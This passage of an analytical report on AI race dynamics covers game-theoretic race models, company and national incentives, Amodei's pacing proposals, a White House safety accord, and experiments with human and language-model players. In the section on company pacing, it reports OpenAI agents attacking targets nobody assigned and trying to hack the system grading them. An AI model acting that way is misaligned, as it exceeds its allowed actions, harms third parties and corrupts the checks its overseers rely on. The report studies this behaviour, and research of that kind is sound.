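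This breaks down when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology is so dangerous that each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did. If a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the average delay is shorter, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

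The effect of weaker rivalry on this limit depends on which part of profits changes. The example uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If a rival's progress hurts less, so that β falls to 0.1 while α stays the same, the longest safe delay shrinks from 15 to 12, because endless racing is less unpleasant and firms have less reason to escape it. If α also falls by 0.15, firms lose part of the premium for getting ahead, and the longest safe delay grows to about 21. Diffusion seems more likely to lower both α and β, because when a rival can adopt what a firm builds, the firm gains less by leading and loses less by trailing.

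Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop, however good the news. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can assign some probability to its rival being reckless and never stopping. Even with almost instant news, every equilibrium in the example ends in disaster if a firm puts the chance that its rival is sensible below about 5%. Removing the entire premium for getting ahead lowers this threshold only to about 3%. The thresholds are so low because the technology in the example is very dangerous and firms keep their profits after stopping. A less extreme example would require more trust.

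Faster news can even make things worse at first. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which sensible firms stop at once. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, there is no such equilibrium, because a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival has really stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Below 0.6, a firm that stops first can count on a sensible rival to follow quickly enough, so stopping becomes possible again.

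### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, when AI is ready and each side must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Let *V* now be the value of an AI that works, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance it is safe, and *D* the loss each side suffers in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*.

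Suppose π is 0.8 and *I* is 10. The disaster term is the same for the leader and the follower, so leading is better than following whenever 0.8*V* is more than 10, or *V* is above 12.5. The size of the disaster, *D*, affects only whether the leader expects a gain, which requires *V* above 37.5 when *D* is 100 and above 262.5 when *D* is 1,000. The "suicide region" is the range of *V* in which leading is better than following but the leader still expects a loss. Raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 widens it from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–262.5.

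In the 2013 model, where *e* = *G*/(*V* + *D*), a larger disaster makes competitors more careful because each can make its own AI safer. In the preemption model, π is the same whoever deploys, and a competitor can only deploy now or let the rival deploy now.

The result depends heavily on that second assumption. More research time raises π in the model, so both sides would gain by waiting together. Suppose *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000, and a joint delay would raise π from 0.8 to 0.95. If one side deploys now, it expects −130 and the other expects −200. If it deploys after the delay, it expects 35 and the other expects −50. A larger disaster makes the delay more valuable to both, but neither can have it if the other is about to deploy. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race has begun and mutual restraint becomes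 an equilibrium once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

A side that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it estimates π at 0.8 for its own AI and 0.7 for the rival's, deploying first prevents 0.1*D* in expected damage, so a larger disaster makes it hurry more. With *D* = 100, the benefit is 10, which offsets the whole cost of deploying, so the side would deploy however little the AI was worth.

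Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first. If the follower gets a share *S* of *V* and the leader gets the rest, the value at which a side deploys rises from *I*/π to *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. In the example, it doubles from 12.5 to 25 when *S* is a quarter, and at an equal split neither side hurries to deploy first. The paper calculates that, for the two sides to wait as long as is best for them jointly, the follower's share must be 0.40 when *D* is 100 and 0.49 when *D* is 1,000, so a worse disaster calls for a more equal split.

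Diffusion raises the follower's payoff without reducing the leader's. With a first-mover share of *f*, leading is worthwhile only if π*fV* is more than *I*. If *f* falls from 1 to 0.25, the value of *V* above which a side deploys rises from 12.5 to 50. When *D* is 100, this eliminates the range of *V* in which a side deploys at an expected loss, but when *D* is 1,000, that range still runs from 50 to 262.5. Eliminating it would require an *f* below 0.05.

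Monitoring the rival helps less here than it does in *Racing to Ruin*. A leader can take its time if it sees that the rival is years from finishing, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Which results depend on expectations?

| Model | What stands for the value of winning | Effect of a smaller value | What still depends on the rival |
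|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | Enmity, *e* | Risk in the safest equilibrium falls or stays the same | Whether the safest equilibrium occurs |
| Stafford and Trager | Winner's gain plus loser's loss | Can make a deal impossible | Whether each expects a race if it breaks the deal |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Premium for getting ahead | Permanent racing needs a lower hazard | Racing or pacing, between the two cutoffs |
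| Fudenberg and Koh | Premium for getting ahead, or γ | Firms stop sooner and can tolerate slower news | Whether firms stop at all, if news is slow or trust is low |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The part of the prize that isn't shared | Each side waits until AI is worth more | Whether waiting means the rival deploys |

A smaller prize gap increases the danger only in *The IAEA Solution*, because sharing a discovery in that model halves its value to the leader. In the other four models, a smaller gap leads to more restraint, except in the *Racing to Ruin* case where a rival's progress hurts a firm less but the firm's own progress benefits it as much as before.

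The last column is a larger problem for the hope that the diffusion view alone will slow a race. Two governments could both come to believe that second place is nearly as good as first and still race because each expects the other to. Evidence about what the rival is doing might change that expectation, but evidence about the economic gains from AI wouldn't. Gan's model of AI companies leaves this problem out because its labs fix their speed at the start.

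## Whose prize drives the race, the country's or the company's?

Ding's argument is about what countries gain from AI, but companies choose most of the safety precautions. Most of the danger in Gan's model comes from a prize that goes to one company. A country may have little reason to care who finishes first, even when its companies have a lot to gain or lose from the result.

### One race, two sets of payoffs

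Suppose two countries each have one AI company, and one company builds a safe AI first. Businesses and households in both countries buy it, and each country gains 1,000 from using it, after paying the seller. The winning company makes a profit of 40, and the other makes 4 from the customers it keeps. A disaster leaves everybody with 0.

| | Own company wins | Rival wins | Prize gap | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
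| The company | 40 | 4 | 36 | 0.90 |
| The country (its users and its company) | 1,040 | 1,004 | 36 | 0.035 |

The gap is 36 in both rows, because the losing country misses out only on its company's profit. But 36 is 90% of what the company could win and 3.5% of what the country could win. In the race-to-the-precipice model, with µ = 1 and every capability known, the average risk of disaster is 63% if the companies choose the safety effort and 3% if the countries do.

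Skipping a round of tests might raise a company's chance of winning from 50% to 60% and the chance of a disaster from 0 to 1%. The company's expected profit rises from 22 to about 25, so it skips the tests, even though its country's expected gain falls from 1,022 to about 1,015.

If both companies are in the same country, that country gets 1,044 whichever company wins, so its *e* is 0, while each company's is still 0.9. Much of the real race is like this, since Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all American.

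Wider adoption can make a race between companies more dangerous. Suppose each company also has a business worth 20 today, which a disaster would destroy. Each company's *e* is then 36/60, or 0.6. If adoption doubles the market, the winner's profit rises to 80 and the loser's to 8, and *e* rises to 72/100, or 0.72. When no company knows its own capability or its rivals', this raises the risk of disaster from 17% to 31%. The risk rises because the companies have more to win, while their existing businesses are worth the same.

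### How much does a leading company keep?

Nobody has measured a company's *e*. It depends on how long a lead lasts and how much a company can charge while it has one.

Leads between countries have been short. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a gap in test scores doesn't translate directly into time. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models "several months or more" behind the American ones, a lead long enough to win customers.

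The lead among American companies has changed hands, and so far leading has brought high hopes but little profit. Anthropic, founded by researchers who left OpenAI, was winning the commercial race by September 2026, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf, a critic of the company, notes that it was telling investors about a 30 trillion dollar market when it had managed only two profitable quarters in a row. The 30 trillion is what customers might one day spend, and a seller would keep only part of it.

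Investors don't seem to think that second place is worthless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If those were the payoffs for first and second place, *e* would be 0.3. But OpenAI's valuation includes its chance of still winning. A company that had definitely lost would be worth less, so 0.3 is probably too low.

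Competition on price also limits what a winner keeps. Some companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A seller can't charge much more for its own model than its extra usefulness over these models is worth to the customer. If the best free model does nine-tenths of the job, the leader can charge for little more than the last tenth.

Whether cheap rivals make companies more careful depends on what else they own. Suppose price competition cuts the profits in the example to a tenth, so that the winner makes 4 and the loser 0.4. For a company with no other business, *e* is still 0.9. For one with a business worth 20, *e* falls from 0.6 to 0.15, because it would now be risking that business for a much smaller prize. Google and Meta have large businesses apart from AI, while a company that sells only AI has less to protect.

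### What a government could require

A government that cares little about who finishes first could require every AI company in the country to take the same precautions. No company would lose its place to a domestic rival, because the rule would slow all of them.

A safety rule may let a foreign company get ahead. Suppose the rule reduces the chance that the country's own company wins from 50% to 30%. With the payoffs above, the country's expected gain from a safe AI falls from 1,022 to about 1,015, or by 0.7%. If the chance of avoiding a disaster is 60% without the rule, the rule makes up for this loss once it raises that chance to 60.4%.

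A government that believes the loser gets nothing will instead think that the expected gain from a safe AI falls from 520 to 312 under the same rule. To break even, the rule would have to raise the chance of avoiding a disaster from 60% to 100%. Such a government would reject almost any rule that slowed its companies, however well the rule worked.

Both calculations assume that the foreign company is as careful as the domestic one. If the foreign company is more reckless, a rule that helps it win also adds danger, so the domestic government would want a larger gain in safety at home before accepting the rule.

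A government may also adopt its companies' view of what winning is worth. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt and filled with industry insiders. In 2021 the commission warned that the country was not ready to compete with China and called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Abiri likewise blames the appeal of deregulation partly on companies that want freedom from oversight. Companies may believe what they tell officials, but they would have a reason to say it even if they didn't.

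### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". In September 2026 a reporter asked the president whether the industry should slow down. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also argued that winning would help to deal with the risks. In the race models, that is true only if the rival would be less careful and the winner doesn't give up too much safety to finish first.

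American policy has mostly matched these words. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it never became law. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a later proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) found Congress divided and inactive two months before the midterm elections.

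The administration also promotes adoption, but much of its effort targets other countries. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation offered allies American AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Such sales also add to the first-mover share. At home, in September, Trump opened America.gov, a website that uses AI to help people find federal services. That is adoption in Ding's sense, but on a much smaller scale than reorganising whole industries.

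China's declared aims are closer to the diffusion view. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as pursuing AI as a general-purpose technology for the whole economy rather than pursuing AGI. The "AI Plus" programme is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. But the programme doesn't show that Beijing is unconcerned about coming second, because China also backs its own chips and models, its armed forces want AI for attack and defence, and Ding thinks its leaders overrate leading sectors. American companies have given Washington a more alarming picture. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

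If Brookings is right that China mainly wants to put AI to use, China's *e* would be low, and the American lead would give the United States more room to be careful than American officials suppose. But Chinese AI companies also compete for customers, and their *e* could be as high as that of American companies.

### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Abiri argues that a country that gives up safety rules to win the race harms itself, even if it cares only about its own security. The case for giving them up holds only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down a great deal, and hurrying makes the country safer.

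Abiri points to the shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems and says that giving up permanent safety for a lead of a few months is a bad trade. But a short lead leaves less room for caution. Suppose a country's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, and its rival's *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because first place is now worth less. The leader's safety effort, its lead divided by the rival's *e*, is 0.25 in both cases. Fast diffusion makes the leader more careful only if it reduces the value of winning by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

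The evidence on the second point comes mostly from other industries. Abiri cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. Pollution limits for factories may be a poor guide to the cost of testing an AI model for several months.

Abiri's third argument is the most convincing. If AI capabilities spread within months, dangerous ones do too. A country that races without safeguards soon faces rivals and criminals with the same tools for cyberattacks, and later perhaps for biological weapons. The country's own speed helps create this threat, a hazard externality that also harms the country itself.

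Racing must also be better than the alternatives. Two governments could agree on limits, or each could threaten to retaliate if the other tried to pull far ahead. The more a country expects to dominate its rival by winning, the more reason the rival has to threaten that country before it wins, and both may have nuclear weapons.

The best reply to all this is that AI may be able to improve itself. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its AI starts to speed up its own research tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. Transformer reports a belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, and self-improvement is the usual explanation of how it could. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly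 because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

Self-improvement alone doesn't make first place decisive, though. The rival in the example reaches the same point six months later, speeds up in the same way, and is still six months behind. If each country only wants to use AI in its factories and hospitals, the runner-up loses six months of gains. The leader wins for good only if it does something in those six months that the rival can't undo, such as disabling the rival's data centres or nuclear forces, or if its larger supply of chips lets it keep pulling further ahead. Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and shouldn't squander it.

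People who accept the diffusion view may therefore still doubt that it covers AI of this kind, and even a small doubt can raise the risk a lot. In the first example, the country's *e* was 0.035. If its government sees a one-in-five chance that the loser ends up with nothing, the loser's expected payoff falls from 1,004 to about 803, and *e* rises to 0.23. When both capabilities are known, the average risk then rises from 3% to 21%. A government that thinks Ding is probably right can still accept most of that danger.

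Another reason to want first place is political and doesn't depend on economics or speed. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a committee of the House of Representatives that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably carry authoritarianism with it. Someone who believes this would see a rival's win as a serious loss even if the rival's AI were safe and every country's factories gained equally, so evidence about productivity can't change that view.

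Beall (2025), at the same hearing, argued that America could win the commercial race but that the race to superintelligence could be "only survived", because nobody would control the result. If that is right, the first-mover share in the superintelligence race is close to zero, because the winner loses too. Beall suggested a narrow dialogue with China, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify the other's compliance.

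### When companies ask for a common limit

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. The essay gave two reasons, self-improvement and an incident at OpenAI. A large group of the company's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

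Under the proposal, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone, which makes promises checkable and barely slows a company down. The second step, which would slow companies down, depends on the whole industry. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. He doesn't say that Anthropic is unable to slow down by itself, but the division of the steps fits the models' prediction that a company will readily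 act alone when doing so doesn't affect its place in the race, and will ask for a common rule when it does. He promises that companies would lose no commercial advantage by slowing down together, which no company could guarantee itself if it slowed down alone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with the proposal, and Garekar also lists Google's leaders as supporters. Karpf was suspicious because Anthropic was ahead, and a slowdown that held everyone in place would keep it there. That could explain why Anthropic wanted limits, but not why its rivals did. They may have shared the worry behind the proposal, or they may have welcomed a plan that would slow Anthropic but not bind them until somebody wrote a rule.

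What the companies signed two weeks later was weaker. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
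- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). That is close to the opposite of saying that companies can't act alone. The accord's four layers cover how carefully a company builds its AI, and none limits how fast. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves.

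The accord's outside auditors make it a little harder for a company to break its promise in secret, but they report to the company's own board, so rivals may never hear of a breach. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and those meetings could produce a common limit if the government allowed it. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Basu's article also describes the pressure inside a company. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman, meanwhile, said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public investors to make such decisions harder. Neither event proves that competition led the executives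 to dismiss the warnings, since companies can ignore warnings for many reasons.

By November Amodei was asking for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a governed pace for frontier development. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company's *e* is lower than its profits alone would suggest, though this is a chief executive's account of his own company.

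Of these proposals, the speed limit on self-improvement matters most to what each country stands to win or lose, since self-improvement is the main reason to think that the first country could win permanently. If both the United States and China kept to such a limit, coming second would be safer for each. If only the United States did, its companies would give up the advantage that its government fears China will gain. Amodei therefore wants safety talks with China while American export controls stay in place. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't slow either country's AI development.

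## Do people and research teams cut more corners when being first is worth more?

The race models assume that competitors work out their best replies exactly. People often don't, so we should check whether they take less care as winning becomes worth more. The cleanest test would run the same race several times, change only the gap between the prizes for first and second place, and count the precautions that players skip. Recent experiments on AI races varied other factors, and the best evidence on real research teams comes from biology.

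### An AI race with human players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited about 340 people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company developing a new technology. Their game is a playable version of the race in *To regulate or not*. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know when it would end.

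The company that got further won a prize of 100, and companies that tied shared it. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser kept its earnings from the rounds, and a winner's setback did not harm its rival.

A company that always chose Unsafe earned about 20 from the rounds of an average race, so winning was worth about 120, losing about 20 and a setback 0. That makes *e* roughly 0.8, as in the careful-or-hasty example.

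Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that each person's taste for gambles, measured beforehand, would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Their regressions suggest slightly less Unsafe play at the two higher risks than at 10%, although one figure's caption gives the opposite result.

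Players responded much more clearly to their rivals' choices. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high as after the rival chose Safe. That would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 70%. However, two reckless players who happen to meet can look as if they are copying each other. In a second analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the effect is smaller and just short of statistical significance.

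The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player trailed by raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The effect of being ahead is hard to separate from a tendency to choose Unsafe, because choosing Unsafe is also how players get ahead.

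Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect. Still, the strong response to a rival's last move fits the models of races over time, in which a competitor holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play this race and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Several of the seven are small, cheap models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

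AI models with similar averages could follow different rules. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People were far less sensitive to the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of how strategies for the game spread through a population. If players respond strongly to payoffs, it predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model matched the human data best when they assumed that players hardly responded to payoffs.

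The share of Unsafe choices did not consistently rise or fall with more competitors. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs per round also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

Unsafe play rose by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when a sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling. Among humans, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

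It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this on another small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers relabelled Safe and Unsafe as P and Q. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison.

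### Experiments that changed the prize

Both studies fixed the prize at 100 in every race. They show how players react to danger and to rivals, but they don't directly test whether a larger prize makes players less careful.

Even without the prize, players in this game would have an incentive to choose Unsafe, because it also pays more in each round. With no prize and a maximum risk of 10%, a player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe rival would expect about 19 from an average race, compared with 9 for always choosing Safe. Han and colleagues' original model has the same feature.

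Economists have run contests in which they varied the winner's share of the reward. Summarising a series of these experiments from 1987 onwards, Fernández Domingos and Han say that people often take more risk when the contest is closer to winner-take-all. People also often take more risk when they are unlikely to win. The size of the effect depends on the contest's rules, the players' sex and whether they won or lost earlier rounds.

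This supports the direction of the race models' prediction. But few of these contests resemble a technology race, in which the risky choice brings faster progress and the danger builds up over time. The contests also involve small sums and short sessions, while a research team may spend years on a project that decides its members' careers.

### What does coming second cost a scientist?

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the attention. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much less the second team gets. It uses the Protein Data Bank, a public database to which journals require scientists to upload their results before publication. The database hides each result until release, usually two to six months after upload. If two teams upload the same protein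 before either result is released, both have finished the work without seeing the other's answer.

They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, a split of 56 to 44, and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. If we measure the payoff in citations and count a failed project as 0, *e* was 0.21. Race models often assume that the loser gets nothing, which would make *e* equal to 1.

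Papers that came out within a month of each other did equally well, while a paper eight months behind received about half as many citations as the earlier one. Some teams may have been slow because their work was weaker, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Reputation also mattered. A well-known lab that beat a lesser-known one got 65% of the citations, while a lesser-known lab that beat a well-known one got 46%.

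Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project. The biologists estimated the chance that a rival would beat them to publication, and what would happen if the rival's paper appeared in *Science*. The last column of the table covers the races most like this scenario, in which one team published in a leading journal and the loser learned early that it had lost.

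| | What biologists expected | All projects or races | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told the business school magazine Kellogg Insight (2025). Some of the fear may be reasonable, since scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. The biologists may also have been thinking of looser overlap than two teams solving the same protein. But they overestimated the penalty for coming second by so much that these points probably explain only part of the error.

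### How fear of second place shortens the work

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models how the reward for being first affects the quality of research. Two scientists work on the same project, and neither knows when the other started. Spending more time improves the result but raises the chance of finishing second. The first to finish gets a larger share of the project's value.

Suppose a scientist's rival is certain to be working on the same project and is equally likely to have started at any time from a year before the scientist to a year after. An extra month of work then lowers the scientist's chance of coming first by about 4 percentage points. If second place is worth 79% of first, as the citations suggest, the extra month lowers the scientist's expected reward by about 1%. If second place is worth only 41%, as the biologists believed, it lowers the expected reward by about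 3.5%. An extra month that would make the result 2% better is worth taking only in the first case.

These figures do not include any loss from waiting for the reward. As in the race-to-the-precipice model, they would not change if the whole project were ten times as valuable. But a more valuable project gets less care here because it attracts more rivals.

The calculation suggests that scientists would take more care if they learned how much second place is really worth. Hill and Stein hope that better information would reduce the worry about coming second, but they didn't test whether it changes how people work. Such a test would help in evaluating the diffusion view of AI, since officials and executives may also overrate what the winner gets.

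Some journals have tried to make second place more valuable by accepting papers from teams that a rival has recently beaten. The trade magazine Lab Manager describes a model by Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues in which this protection reduces the temptation to rush and gives researchers time to collect more data. Tiokhin warns that the policy is "no panacea". Comparing research quality before and after journals adopted it would come close to a field test of the race models' prediction.

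### Do scientists rush the most important proteins?

To test their model, Hill and Stein estimated how much credit scientists could expect for solving each protein. They predicted each paper's citations from facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They measured quality with scores that scientists can't inflate because the database calculates or checks them itself. These scores include how sharp the image is and how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data. The sample contains 20,434 protein structures.

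Proteins near the top of the range of promise (the 90th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th), whose chance was about 6%. Teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months faster than the 1.8 years typical for the less promising ones. The promising structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, so a typical one was worse than roughly three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

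The difference in quality shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein took the size of each protein into account, in case important proteins are harder to solve. It also held within the work of individual lab leaders, so it wasn't just that careless scientists chose the most exciting projects.

Hill and Stein's best check on whether competition lowers quality uses publicly funded groups whose job is to solve the structures of as many different proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams, so they had much less to gain by coming first. Both kinds of team did work of about the same quality on the least promising proteins, but the other teams' quality fell much faster as proteins became more promising. The publicly funded groups spent longer on promising proteins, while the other teams spent less time. Hill and Stein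 attribute the difference to competition, which by this measure made the other teams finish promising proteins more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of their work by 0.4 standard deviations.

Comparing these two kinds of team is the closest the field evidence comes to varying the value of being first. But scientists were not randomly assigned to them, and the publicly funded groups worked on simpler proteins and had larger teams. Those groups may also have cared a little about being first, which would make the estimate too low.

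Hill and Stein therefore added a survey that randomly varied what each scientist read. Among 309 structural biologists, those told to expect publication in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those told to expect a lesser journal. In a second question, biologists told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The threat of a rival reduced the number of quality checks they planned by only 3.4%, but it reduced the most important ones, such as repeating the main experiment, by 5 to 10%.

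The same survey went to researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and 8,237 replied. Scientists in every field said they would work faster if they expected a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. The projects were imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the survey could understate how much they skip.

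The survey varied whether a rival existed, and the database comparison looked at projects that differed in how promising they were. Neither varied how much more first place was worth than second. Together they show that scientists who fear losing a race give up some quality for speed, but not how much quality would return if second place were worth more.

### How far do protein structures resemble frontier AI?

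In both biology and AI races, a few teams work in parallel towards a similar goal and keep much of their work secret until release, and the most valuable projects attract the most rivals. The payoffs are less alike, because biologists compete for credit while AI companies compete for customers and investment. A biologist who comes second still publishes a finished result of nearly the same value, but an AI company that comes second might lose most of its customers.

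A rushed protein structure is easy to identify and can be repaired. Later teams solved many of the same proteins again, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap between the first structures and the ones Hill and Stein think unhurried teams would have produced. Repeating the work typically costs $120,000 per protein, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Drug design may also suffer in the meantime, because blurred structures are of little use for it. About 35% of the ordinary teams' structures weren't sharp enough.

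The teams that rushed didn't bear most of the burden of these repairs, so the biology shows people hurrying when much of the harm falls on others, as it does in Gan's model of AI labs. But a poor structure rarely harms anyone directly, and it doesn't destroy the credit of every other team in the field. AI developers risk something much worse, so a developer that considered its own losses in a disaster would have a stronger reason to be careful than a biologist has.

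It is uncertain whether people would respond to that reason. A biologist who rushes almost always gets a slightly worse result, but an AI developer who rushes may get a product that works perfectly, with a small chance of catastrophe, so it could rush many times before anything went wrong. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment faced a similar risk, of losing everything they had earned, and they chose Unsafe just as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.
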